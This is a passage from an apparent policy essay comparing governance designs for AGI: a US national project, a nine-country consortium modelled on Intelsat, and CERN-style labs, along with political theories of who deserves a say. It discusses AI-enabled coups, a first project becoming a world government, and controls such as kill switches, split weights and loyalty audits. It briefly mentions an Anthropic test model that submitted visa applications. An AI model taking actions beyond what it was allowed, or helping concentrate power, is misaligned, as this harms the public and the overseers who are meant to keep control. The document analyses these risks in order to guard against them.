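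The companies will therefore choose their own auditors, and committees of their own boards will judge the results. Senator Warren has a point when she says that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. But the government side is not very independent either. The task force's leaders work for the president, and Congress has no part in it. Michael, who will build the system for reporting failures, works for the department that blacklisted Anthropic. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. He may treat Anthropic fairly, but the company has little protection if he does not.

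A president who created a national AGI project by announcement would choose both its managers and its supervisors. Anyone who wants public ownership for democratic reasons should therefore want Congress to write limits on the project into law before it begins.

### Safeguards inside a national project

Hadshar and Davidson suggest most of the restraints below, some only in outline. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that AI systems should refuse to help anyone seize power, and the protection against dismissal comes from Sanders's bill.

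| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The project only trains and tests basic models, and private companies adapt and sell them | Officials keeping advanced AI from everyone else | The project still has each new model first |
| The project must sell models slightly less advanced than its best | A growing lead over everyone outside | Dangerous abilities spread to more people |
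| The project may not lobby, advertise or invest in media companies | Officials using its money to gain political influence | Other parts of government could still use its models for propaganda |
| It must publish its systems' abilities and its risk assessments | Secret development of tools for a coup | Officials may classify the important parts |
| Outside experts check models for hidden loyalties | One person secretly controlling systems that others rely on | The experts need full access and reliable tests |
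| Models refuse to help anyone seize power illegally | Leaders replacing reluctant soldiers and officials with obedient AI | Whoever controls the training can remove the refusal |
| The president can dismiss the project's overseers only for misconduct or neglect | A president removing people who object | The president still appoints them, and may challenge the rule in court |

Most of these are promises that a later government could break. Hadshar and Davidson make a similar point about market mechanisms and checks and balances inside a single project, which they say would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling good models loses money to its rivals, but a national project could stop selling them whenever officials changed the policy.

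The duty to sell slightly older models is different, because officials could not easily take back what the project had already sold. Hadshar and Davidson propose it for a leading company, but Congress could apply it to a national project too. The project would have to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods) used for its best one. If its best model had used 10²⁷ operations, for example, rivals could buy one that had used 10²⁶, so they would always be behind, but by at most a factor of ten.

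That would also be the hardest safeguard for a security-minded government to accept. Every sale would create another copy that a foreign state or a terrorist group could steal, and nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Congress would have to decide, before the project was far ahead of everyone else, how much of that danger to accept to keep the project's directors from becoming too powerful.

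## The case for a project run by several countries

A later American government could remove most of the safeguards that Congress could build into a national AGI project. Other countries could help keep them in place if they owned part of the project and changes needed their agreement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers on this idea, favours a project led by several governments. Forethought describes most of the papers as work in progress and says it has no plans to take them further.

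### Why the first AGI project could become a world government

Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows when its written rules are unclear. Forethought expects most projects to give their own governing board the final say, which would also give the board control of any later systems the AGI helped build. If AGI improved itself very quickly into superintelligence, the board might gain a lead that nobody could challenge. It could automate almost the whole economy, build an army of machines, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would give power back only if it chose to. The project would then be a world government in practice.

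The first developer could come to rule others only if progress were very fast, continued for a long time and did not depend on outsiders for things such as chips. If competitors caught up within months, the first developer would be rich or powerful but would not rule anyone. Forethought thinks there is not enough evidence to dismiss the scenario, and claims only that taking it seriously strengthens the case for certain kinds of project.

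Forethought concludes that a government should lead. Company boards exist to supervise businesses, and nobody has tried using them to govern a population. A chief executive with AGI might ignore the board. Forethought also expects that once a government saw what was happening in a private project, it would take over in a hurry and without involving its allies.

It also concludes that several governments should share control, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But a consortium would be harder to restrain from outside than a single country, because it would have more military power, might contain every important chip supplier, and would face fewer potential opponents. The voting rules therefore matter a great deal, because if the members failed to control the consortium through their votes, hardly anyone else could.

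### MacAskill's design

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out such rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He made the proposal very specific so that people could criticise it, and he expects many of the details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry depends on their companies. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Any government could become an ordinary member by buying shares and accepting the rules. Companies and individuals could buy non-voting shares.

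He divides ownership as follows.

- The United States gets 52%.
- The other eight founders get 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing" get 10%. Half of this is split equally between countries and half according to population.
- The remaining 23% is for sale in stages.

The project would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations only if the project approved and could check that the model would be unable to automate much of AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because a project far ahead of everyone else could stop for a few months when its systems became dangerous without losing its lead.

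Several rules are meant to prevent any one member, chiefly the United States, from using AGI to dominate the rest. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which are allocated by share ownership. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company does the work, what principles the AI follows, when to release it and whether to amend the treaty. The AI's principles should rule out loyalty to any single country or person. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of every model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and six founders would have to agree before anyone could combine the parts.

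A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had neither trained a model above the limit without permission nor attacked a member. Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Only members could buy the most advanced chips. The project would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that were not in good standing. A government that had never signed the treaty would therefore have to obey its main rule or do without most of what AGI produced.

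### How Intelsat divided power

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat is a useful precedent because the United States led in satellite technology and could have gone ahead alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing an American system on other countries would have undermined that.

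The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in 1964. Members invested capital and received a return on it, and their votes depended on how much they used the system. At first the organisers estimated use from international telephone traffic and long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the American mainland. Including the domestic calls helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. The agreement guaranteed that the American share would never fall below 50.5%.

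Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes from other members worth 12.5% of the total, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

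The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate, and a permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), every country had one vote in an Assembly, which decided on treaty amendments but could mostly only make recommendations about general policy. A Board of Governors ran the system, with votes weighted by use, and no governor could cast more than 40% of them. The Board could decide an important question with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the weighted votes, or of all but three governors, however few votes they had. A country with 40% of the votes could therefore block the first route but not the second.

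The American share went on falling as other countries used the system more. By 1997, when Intelsat had 141 member countries, it was 18% (Gleason 1997, *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform*). Gleason, a US Commerce Department official, complained that important decisions were political and often took several meetings held weeks or months apart. He also cited an economist's finding that Intelsat charged every country the same rates, but its direct customers in many poor countries were state telephone monopolies, many of which charged callers some of the highest prices anywhere. Governments that received a share of AGI profits could similarly keep the money from their citizens.

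Intelsat is weakest as a precedent for renegotiation. In 1964 the United States and its allies expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. An American lead in AGI might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence later. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members could put off agreeing permanent terms until five years after AGI exists or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the allies would have gone years without building their own frontier models, and might have only kill switches and chip supplies to bargain with.

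### Whether the other founders could restrain the United States

With 52% of the votes, the United States would decide every ordinary question alone. The other countries, with at most 48%, could block US proposals on major questions but could not pass their own without US support.

Requiring six founders to agree would make that veto real, since the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners. But MacAskill's draft treaty omits this requirement and asks only for two thirds of the votes, which would protect the allies far less than it seems to. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need almost another 15% of the votes, about what the other eight founders hold together. Companies' shares carry no votes, however, and the 10% for countries in good standing probably carries none, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

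At the start, then, the founders might be the only voters, with 67 of every 100 shares. The United States would own 52 of those 67, or 78%, and could make any major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Even if the 10% did carry votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, still slightly more than two thirds. MacAskill probably did not intend this, and adding the missing requirement would fix it. The allies would need to insist on that change, because an American negotiator would have good reason to prefer the current draft.

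The list of major decisions also leaves out some powers that could matter more than the ones on it, such as deciding who gets security clearance, who can access the training process and who checks the models for hidden loyalties. A simple majority, meaning the United States, would presumably decide all of these. Forethought says the United States would run the project day to day, which makes the plan easier for Americans to accept and avoids bureaucratic trouble. But someone planning a coup would target this daily work.

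Kill switches might help, but MacAskill does not specify how many founders would have to agree to use them. New Zealand's prime minister could stop the whole project if one founder were enough, while the United States and three friendly governments could block a shutdown if six were needed. Splitting the weights would protect stored copies better than copies in use, because a model's weights normally have to be decrypted inside the machines that run it, and a country that controlled those machines might find a way to copy them.

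More countries would also mean more opportunities for spies. Bostrom thinks that keeping secrets could be daunting even in a project limited to allies, whose staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it might be impossible to stop the technology spreading, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. The paper suggests giving a few founders full access to the technology and later members much less. The Five Eyes have shared secrets for decades, so this could work for at least five of the nine founders. But later members would have less information with which to judge what the project was doing.

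### Whether Washington would agree in time

Bostrom expects a treaty to take much longer than issuing shares, and international organisations often take years to set up. Intelsat is the best counterexample. In August 1962 Congress passed the law that led to it, and the members signed two years later. But it was quick partly because the United States refused to negotiate through the United Nations or with developing countries, which it expected to demand one vote per country. When Intelsat had many more members, negotiating the text of its permanent agreement took from February 1969 to May 1971, and the agreement didn't come into force until February 1973. A multinational AGI project therefore probably couldn't both start quickly and include most of the world from the start.

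The American government would also need a reason to share something it could own outright, and MacAskill offers several. Allies would pay part of the cost, which could reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade. The United States would pay $520 billion of that, in proportion to its shares. It would also have priority for chips, and could more easily recruit scientists who would refuse to help one country dominate the others.

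Allies could also make threats. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that advanced chip factories need, and the Netherlands could withhold them or sell them to China. Democracies could close their markets to American AI or start building their own. MacAskill recommends that a few of them form a bloc before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. He admits that many of these threats seem very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently once they believe superintelligence is close and fear losing all their power to whoever builds it.

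That belief would affect Washington too. An American president who expected superintelligence within two years would have much more to lose from a chip embargo, but also much more to gain from being the sole owner of superintelligence. MacAskill answers that his plan requires so little of the United States that even weak threats might be enough. This is plausible, but reducing what the plan requires of the United States also reduces how much it protects anyone from the United States.

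Bostrom adds that AI companies would rather run their own projects than work as contractors for nine governments, and that investors could provide money that many governments would struggle to find. He does see two attractions for other countries, which might find an official partnership of governments more dignified than a foreign company and would be more likely to avoid American tax on their share of the profits.

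### A research centre like CERN

Europeans more often propose copying CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie suggested a multinational laboratory in 1949, and 11 countries signed the first agreement a little over two years later, according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*. CERN's members pay roughly according to national income, but each has one vote. They share the cost of machines that none could easily afford alone. CERN publishes what it finds, whereas Intelsat sold a service and paid its owners a return.

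CERN's voting rules are fairer to small countries than MacAskill's, since Germany cannot outvote Portugal by paying more. CERN's openness suits particle physics but would be reckless for a system that could help someone build a weapon. Bostrom points out that a CERN for AI would not by itself stop anyone else from developing AGI.

The existing plans are also small by the industry's standards. *CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), asks for €35 billion over three years to research trustworthy AI, roughly a twentieth of the $895 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to purchases and leases. According to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want a single centre with long-term public money and fear that politicians will use the name for something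 weaker.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the version of such a project politicians might fund would be a laboratory trying to catch up, and that an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would be better. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more hopeful, and proposes that countries other than the two AI superpowers pool their early training work and then bet on promising methods that don't depend on matching American spending. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, doubts that these countries are set up to compete at all, and notes that even xAI has started renting its computing power to Anthropic.

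A catch-up laboratory would give its members models that Washington could not switch off, but it would give them a say in what the leading American company did with AGI only if it became good enough to be a credible threat in negotiations.

Governments are closer to agreeing on inspection than on joint development. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders called for common standards and asked the UN's members to consider a new institution that could verify what developers were doing, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 had endorsed the call by the end of October. Australia, Canada and Germany, three of MacAskill's proposed founding countries, were among the first to sign, but the United States and Britain were not. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has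 gone further and called for like-minded countries to build AI together as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

### How many people would be inside

The nine founding countries have about 763 million people by recent national estimates, or 9.3% of humanity. That is more than twice the American share, but it still leaves out most of the world. If the founders' citizens owned the whole project equally, the Gini coefficient of ownership worldwide would be 0.91, about what Bostrom guesses for open shareholding. MacAskill's shares, however, are far from equal.

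The table shows what each group would receive if the project paid out $350 billion a year and every country outside the founding group was in good standing.

| Group | Share of humanity | Share of the project | Average per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 52% | $530 |
| Eight other founders | 5.1% | 15% | $125 |
| Everyone else | 90.7% | 10% | $5 |
| Whoever buys the rest | – | 23% | – |

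The founders would have paid for their shares, whereas the 10% would be a gift. An American would still have about four times the financial stake of a German or Japanese citizen, and over a hundred times that of someone in the third group. MacAskill admits that his list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only way to get any international control.

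The Philippines would receive about $3 a year per person, so the worker in Manila would do slightly better than under a national project that shared nothing, if the government passed the money on. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would receive about $10,000 per person, because half of the gift is divided equally between countries. Dividing all of it by population would be fairer to individuals and would cost the founders no more.

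A larger founding group could help more with representation than with money. The 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich democracies, have about 17% of the world's people. Founding the project with all of them would bring in France, Italy, Poland and Mexico, among others, but no African country. Adding just India to MacAskill's nine founders would raise their share of the world's population from 9% to about 27%, a larger increase than adding every missing OECD country would bring.

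### Whether to admit only democracies

Forethought gives three reasons for putting a coalition of democracies, rather than the whole world, in charge. The first is that the United States would never give up enough power for a global democracy, and might develop AGI alone if other countries insisted on one.

The second argument is about the variety of moral views the project would represent. Moving from one dictator to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions of people to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a good argument against dictatorship but a weak one for a coalition, because the United States alone has 343 million people. On the same scale, a purely American democracy would already have nearly all of the benefit, and adding the other eight founders would only slightly more than double the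 number of people represented. Counting this way also ignores fairness, because a Nigerian farmer needs a vote just as much however many Canadians already have one.

The third reason is that voters outside the countries most likely to join an AGI project might guard less carefully against a takeover. In a survey of people in 24 countries, 64% thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. This is some evidence for the claim, but governments would cast the votes in an international project, and nearly a third of people in the supposedly safe countries held the same opinion.

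The argument for denying autocracies control of the project is stronger. Since Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, excluding that government would take little democratic representation away from them. Exclusion might also prevent a ruler who already lacks checks at home from gaining control of AGI.

The drawback is that China would probably continue building its own. MacAskill accepts that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but thinks it less feasible and expects vetoes in the Security Council to paralyse it. His compromise is to let China buy shares as an ordinary member. If it bought all 23% on offer, it would have more votes than the eight smaller founders together, but it would hold no part of the encrypted weights and would not be one of the founders who must agree to major decisions. The design therefore gives democracies the strongest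 powers, but an autocracy that bought shares would have more influence than a democracy that couldn't afford them.

Excluding poor democracies is therefore the hardest to justify. A country would need to provide more than 1% of the investment to sit on the project's board, which is more than $10 billion if the project costs $1 trillion. Ghana holds competitive elections but could hardly spend that much. Brazil could, but it still wouldn't be a founder, because MacAskill chose the founders for their intelligence ties and chip industries rather than for how democratic they are. India might also be controversial, since some political scientists now class it as an electoral autocracy.

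Intelsat had a partial solution that MacAskill's design lacks. Any five small investors from the same region could share a governor, however little they had invested, with a limit of two such governors per region and five in all. An AGI project could similarly reserve seats for African and South Asian countries, and count their votes separately on major decisions so that the United States could not outvote them.

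None of this would help people whose governments do not represent them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Chinese and Saudi citizens could take part without their rulers gaining a vote, provided they could speak without being punished when they went home.

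## Who is entitled to a say over AGI

A US national project would exclude about 96% of humanity from decisions about AGI, but the Federal Reserve already excludes the same people from decisions about US monetary policy. When it raises interest rates, a Kenyan government with debts in dollars may have to cut its spending on schools, yet hardly anyone thinks Kenyans should help choose the Federal Reserve's chair. Anyone who objects to a national AGI project because it excludes foreigners has to explain how AGI differs from monetary policy, or accept that Kenyans should have a say over US monetary policy too.

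A vote cannot settle who belongs to the electorate, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. They have tried to solve it with general principles, which give foreigners anything from an equal vote to almost no say.

### Everyone whom a decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the idea to the Roman law maxim that all must approve what touches all. The philosopher Robert Goodin set out the best-known modern version in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). He thinks it makes sense for neighbours and compatriots to vote together because what some of them do usually affects the rest. But shared territory is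 only a rough sign of shared interests, and a poor one when a decision has large effects abroad.

Goodin found that the simplest version of the principle is circular. Who a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Suppose voters must choose between selling an AGI system worldwide and keeping it for American hospitals. If only Americans vote and choose to sell it, a call-centre worker in Manila loses her job, so she should have had a vote. But if she and millions like her vote, they may keep the system in the hospitals, in which case the decision doesn't affect her and she should not have had a vote.

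Goodin avoids the circularity by including everyone whom any possible option might affect. Almost anything could be on the agenda, so nearly everyone would vote on nearly everything. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (Owen, 2012) defends the narrower version, which includes only people whom a decision actually affects.

Giving everyone a vote on everything seems absurd, because people in Peru would then help decide the bus routes in Leeds. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who could vote, but thinks the logic of democracy itself limits what they could vote on. The objection is also weaker for AGI, because both the people building it and the people who fear it expect it to change nearly everyone's life. A worldwide electorate is therefore the right size for deciding whether to build AGI, though it would be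 a very poor way to run a laboratory from day to day.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection, that some decisions belong to one person by right, however much they affect others. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer may change all their lives, but none of them should get a vote on it. The owners of an AI company could argue that selling a product to willing customers is such a decision. They could reasonably say this to a competitor who lost business, but it would be a poor answer to somebody the product might kill.

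Even people who accept the principle disagree about whether everyone's vote should count equally. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare several ways of weighting votes. One gives people more weight the more a decision affects them. The worker in Manila would then count for more than a farmer in Iowa on a question about automating call centres, but the two would count about equally on a question about the risk of human extinction. Another, proposed by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total amount of voting power to divide among decisions as they like. The worker could use most of hers on AGI, while the farmer saved his for water rights.

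A national project fails the test however the votes are weighted, because foreigners have none. A company with shareholders worldwide also fails, because it gives votes to people with money, and the people with most to lose may own no shares. William MacAskill's nine-country project would do somewhat better, but more than 90% of humanity lives outside the founding countries. A weaker version of the principle requires only that affected people have some influence. Fung and Gray, who edited a recent book on the principle, describe people who feel profoundly affected by a democracy's decisions but have no democratic way to influence it. Foreign governments that can ban an AGI product at home give their citizens a little influence of this kind.

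### Everyone whom a state coerces

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from the narrower all-subjected principle, under which a state owes a say to the people it coerces, whether or not they are citizens. He concludes that a democracy has no right to close its borders without giving foreigners a part in the decision.

Abizadeh's argument rests on personal autonomy, or having some control over one's own life. Autonomy requires the mental capacity to make plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from other people's will. Coercion doesn't always damage the first two, but it always damages independence. A slave with a kind master may have plenty of good options and no wish to leave, but the master would still punish an escape. Coercion therefore needs a justification. Abizadeh thinks democrats must let the people being coerced take part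 in the decision. Making laws that are good for them isn't enough, because an enlightened autocrat could do that too. Border guards use force and threats against foreigners, so he concludes that foreigners should have a say over borders.

Somebody can be subject to coercion without ever feeling it. A law against murder threatens people who would never kill anyone, and American border controls threaten Zambians who have no plans to visit the United States. In Abizadeh's definition, a threat subjects someone to coercion only if it meets four conditions:

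1. The person making the threat announces that something will follow if the other person acts in a certain way.
2. The other person believes that this would leave them worse off than not acting, and so has a reason not to act.
3. The threat is made in order to give them that reason.
4. They believe that the person making the threat can and will carry it out.

If the threatened consequence is physical force against the other person, Abizadeh thinks this is enough to invade their autonomy.

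Most of what an AGI project did would not meet this definition. A system that took over the work of a call centre could ruin the worker in Manila without threatening her, so she would have no claim to a vote. If the US government used AGI to disarm the Philippines or threatened to bomb a foreign data centre, the people targeted would have a strong claim. MacAskill's project is harder to judge because it would threaten to cut off AI trade with any country that trained a very large model without permission. This threat doesn't involve physical force, and Abizadeh's definition doesn't settle whether such threats count.

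The main objection is from David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, who distinguishes coercion from prevention in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He argues that closing one option to a person restricts their freedom, but need not undermine their autonomy and does not entitle them to a vote. The objection works if autonomy depends only on having enough good options left. Abizadeh's example of the slave is meant to show that autonomy also depends on independence. Still, Miller's distinction is useful for AGI, because a government that refused to sell its best model abroad would be preventing foreigners from using it, not forcing them to do anything.

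*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* raises a narrower objection, that a state owes democratic justification only to people whom it coerces indefinitely and against their will. This excludes tourists, who can go home. But if the first country to build AGI became a world government in practice, as Forethought fears, nobody could escape it by moving, so foreigners would have a claim to a say even on this stricter view.

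Another objection to Abizadeh is that citizens have more at stake in their country's borders than foreigners do. In reply, he points to migrants who risk drowning to cross them, but he accepts that stakes differ. Foreigners to whom entry matters little might get a small say, those who need it to have a decent life a larger one, and citizens perhaps the largest. No institutions exist to give people a say in this way, but Abizadeh treats his principle as a standard for judging governments. Democracies that denied women the vote similarly fell short of a standard before they changed their laws.

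### Justice among fellow citizens

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a much more restrictive view in a 2005 essay, later published in Spanish as *El problema de la justicia global* (2015). He argued that strong duties of economic justice hold only between members of the same state, because a state forces its laws on its members and also claims to act in their name. Americans must obey US tax law and, as voters, share responsibility for it, so they can demand a justification for the inequalities it leaves in place. The worker in Manila has no such relationship with the US government.

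According to Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), Nagel holds that human rights apply to everyone, but economic and social rights apply only within states. On this view, an AGI project must not kill or enslave foreigners, and rich countries should help people who face starvation because AGI has destroyed their livelihoods, but the project would not owe foreigners an equal share of its profits. Nagel was writing about distribution rather than voting rights, but his reasons also suggest that a government owes a vote only to the people in whose name it acts.

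Nagel's view gives Americans a strong claim to a fair share of AI's profits, but it doesn't favour nationalisation. AI companies operate under American law, so even without nationalisation Nagel would hold the US government responsible for unfair inequalities they create among Americans. The government could correct these inequalities with taxes just as well as with shares in the companies.

Many philosophers think Nagel leaves too large a gap between the extensive duties people have to fellow citizens and those they have to everyone else. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, distinguish a weak version of his view from a strong one. In the weak version, only members of the same state owe each other equality. In the strong version, which they attribute to Nagel and reject, people who don't share a state have only basic humanitarian duties to each other. Countries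 that trade under common rules, for example, may owe each other a hearing and fair treatment, but not equal incomes. A treaty setting up a multinational AGI project could create duties of this intermediate kind.

Another problem is that a government could apparently avoid its duties by coercing people without claiming to act for them. Nagel accepts this for immigration law, which a state enforces against foreigners without asking them to accept it as their own. But he treats colonial governments differently, because they expect the people they rule to uphold their laws. An AGI project that came to govern other countries would be more like colonial rule than immigration enforcement, so its owners would owe those countries' people much more than Nagel thinks they owe foreigners now.

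### Standards for institutions that lack a world electorate

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask what gives bodies such as the World Trade Organization the right to make rules, and reject three familiar answers.

- Consent by states is not enough, because many governments are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on.
- Consent by democratic states is better but still insufficient. A weak country may be unable to afford to stay out, officials at a global body are far removed from any voter, and democratic governments answer only to their own citizens.
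- Global democracy is out of reach. There is no worldwide political community that debates common problems, and a real democracy also needs a free press and protection for minorities.

Their own standard is less demanding. A global institution should normally have the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, and it should provide benefits that people could not get without it. It should also keep to its own stated aims and procedures, and let outsiders scrutinise and challenge those aims.

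Critics could object that this abandons democracy merely because it is difficult. Buchanan and Keohane reply that refusing to support any institution until it is fully just would make the world less just, because progress depends on effective institutions. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, agrees that an international body can earn some legitimacy from the good it does, even if it isn't democratic. These are good arguments about the WTO, which has no army, and Buchanan and Keohane note that global institutions generally lack coercive power. But a project that controlled AGI might have more coercive power than any state, so holding it to an undemanding standard would be much riskier.

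MacAskill's project could meet most of the standard, since its nine founders are democracies and it would promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. It would have difficulty with consent, because the trade ban would make an outside country's agreement about as voluntary as a poor country's membership of the WTO. The project would also have to be open enough for outsiders to challenge it, and its security rules might prevent that.

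The standard does not directly apply to a national project or a company, because neither is a global institution. It becomes relevant if one of them starts making rules for other countries. If the US government used its lead to forbid everyone else from training large models, it would be doing what MacAskill's project would do, but without the consent of even eight allies.

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal have applied this kind of theory to AI. In a 2022 article they argued that AI governance needs at least a minimum of democratic decision-making to be legitimate, and that people too often judge it only by its results. They found that much of existing global AI governance lacked this minimum. Their requirement is stricter than Buchanan and Keohane's standard, and a well-meaning project that kept everyone safe could still fail it.

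### Verdicts on the three arrangements

The table assumes that each arrangement works as its supporters intend, for example that Congress controls the national project. It covers only what each arrangement would owe people outside the countries or companies that own it.

| Theory | US national project | Companies with shareholders worldwide | Nine-country project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle (Goodin) | Fails, because foreigners have no vote | Fails, because votes depend on wealth | Fails, though it includes more people than a US project |
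| All-subjected principle (Abizadeh) | Passes if it only sells products; fails if Washington uses it to coerce foreigners | The same, since Washington could buy the systems and use them in the same way | Unclear for the trade ban; fails if members use force against outsiders |
| Justice within states (Nagel) | Passes if it respects human rights and does not govern foreigners | Same | Same, though a treaty might create further duties |
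| Standard for global institutions (Buchanan and Keohane) | Fails if it makes rules for other countries without their consent | Same | Could pass if consent is voluntary and outsiders can scrutinise it |

None of these theories supports rejecting a national project for excluding foreigners while accepting the companies. Anyone who prefers the companies needs another reason, such as a belief that they would share more money or be less dangerous.

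### A vote is one claim among several

If a factory pollutes a river that flows into another country, the people downstream can demand that it stop and pay for the damage. They might also argue for a share of its profits, because it made money by using their river. They can do all this without asking for seats on the factory's board.

The worker in Manila could make similar claims on an AGI project. Her strongest claim is to protection from physical danger, which even Nagel would accept. Her claim to compensation for a lost job is weaker, because a company that makes a better product doesn't normally owe anything to its rivals' workers. She may have a better claim to payment if a company copied her writing to train its models, since an American writer's claim would rest on the same facts.

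Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also distinguish a share of the benefits from a vote. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who hold different theories of justice, without defending any one theory. They sort the answers under four headings, including "allocation" (who gets what) and "process" (how decisions are made). Under allocation, they argue that everyone alive should get some of the benefit because everyone would bear some of the risk. A person could accept this without believing that everyone should vote.

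A vote might be worth less to the worker than the other claims. She would have one vote among billions, and the majority could still take a risk she thought reckless. An enforceable right against being harmed would protect her better. But somebody has to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and her claim to a say in that decision is the hardest to replace with compensation, because nobody can compensate the dead.

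Giving people money does not satisfy their claim to a say in other cases either. Bostrom imagines an AGI so productive that one shareholder ends up owning 1,000 galaxies. That person could give everyone now alive ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of the galaxies. The recipients would be immensely rich but would still depend on the donor's goodwill. Bostrom recognises that taking part in governing the company is separate from sharing in its wealth.

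Foreigners could also gain some protection well before they gained votes. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, observes that votes for everyone came late in national democracies. Earlier steps included limiting rulers' arbitrary power and making them accountable. An AGI project could start the same way, with treaty limits on how it may use its systems against other countries and a duty to answer those countries' questions.

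### What Bostrom's argument has to assume

Bostrom infers a judgment about a national project's fairness from the number of people it would exclude. This inference assumes that people outside the United States are entitled to some ownership of AGI or influence over it. The all-affected principle would support that assumption, but Nagel's view would not, and Abizadeh's would support it only if the project coerced those people.

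Bostrom doesn't defend this premise, but he doesn't need to against many of his opponents, because their own arguments rely on it. Sanders argues that a few technology magnates have no right to decide humanity's future. If the reason is that AGI will affect all of humanity, American voters have no right to decide alone either.

Supporters of nationalisation can avoid the objection that it excludes foreigners by giving a narrower argument. American law creates AI companies, protects their property and enforces their contracts, so American citizens are entitled to decide what the companies may do. This argument doesn't depend on a claim about humanity as a whole, so the number of foreigners excluded doesn't count against it. But supporters who rely on it can no longer say that a national project would act on the world's behalf.

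If Bostrom's premise is true, it also counts against private companies. Foreigners and most Americans have almost no power over Anthropic or SpaceX today. Even an ideal version of OGI would resemble early nineteenth-century British elections, in which voters had to own or rent enough property to qualify.

Bostrom can still reply that a property qualification open to people from every country may be better than an equal vote for the citizens of one. Both arrangements fail the all-affected principle in its simple form, which doesn't rank them. Choosing between them means deciding whether it is worse to exclude people for being foreign or for being poor. The worker in Manila is foreign and poor, so she would have no vote under either arrangement.

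## How past state projects were overseen

An American would have a vote under a US national project, but the worker in Manila would not. How much influence that vote gives depends on whether voters or their representatives can find out what the project is doing and stop it. The United States has owned strategic technologies before and supervised them in very different ways. The army built the first atomic bombs while hiding them from nearly all of Congress. A civilian commission then took over, answering to a congressional committee with a legal right to be kept informed. NASA ran the Apollo Moon programme in public view.

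### The Manhattan Project

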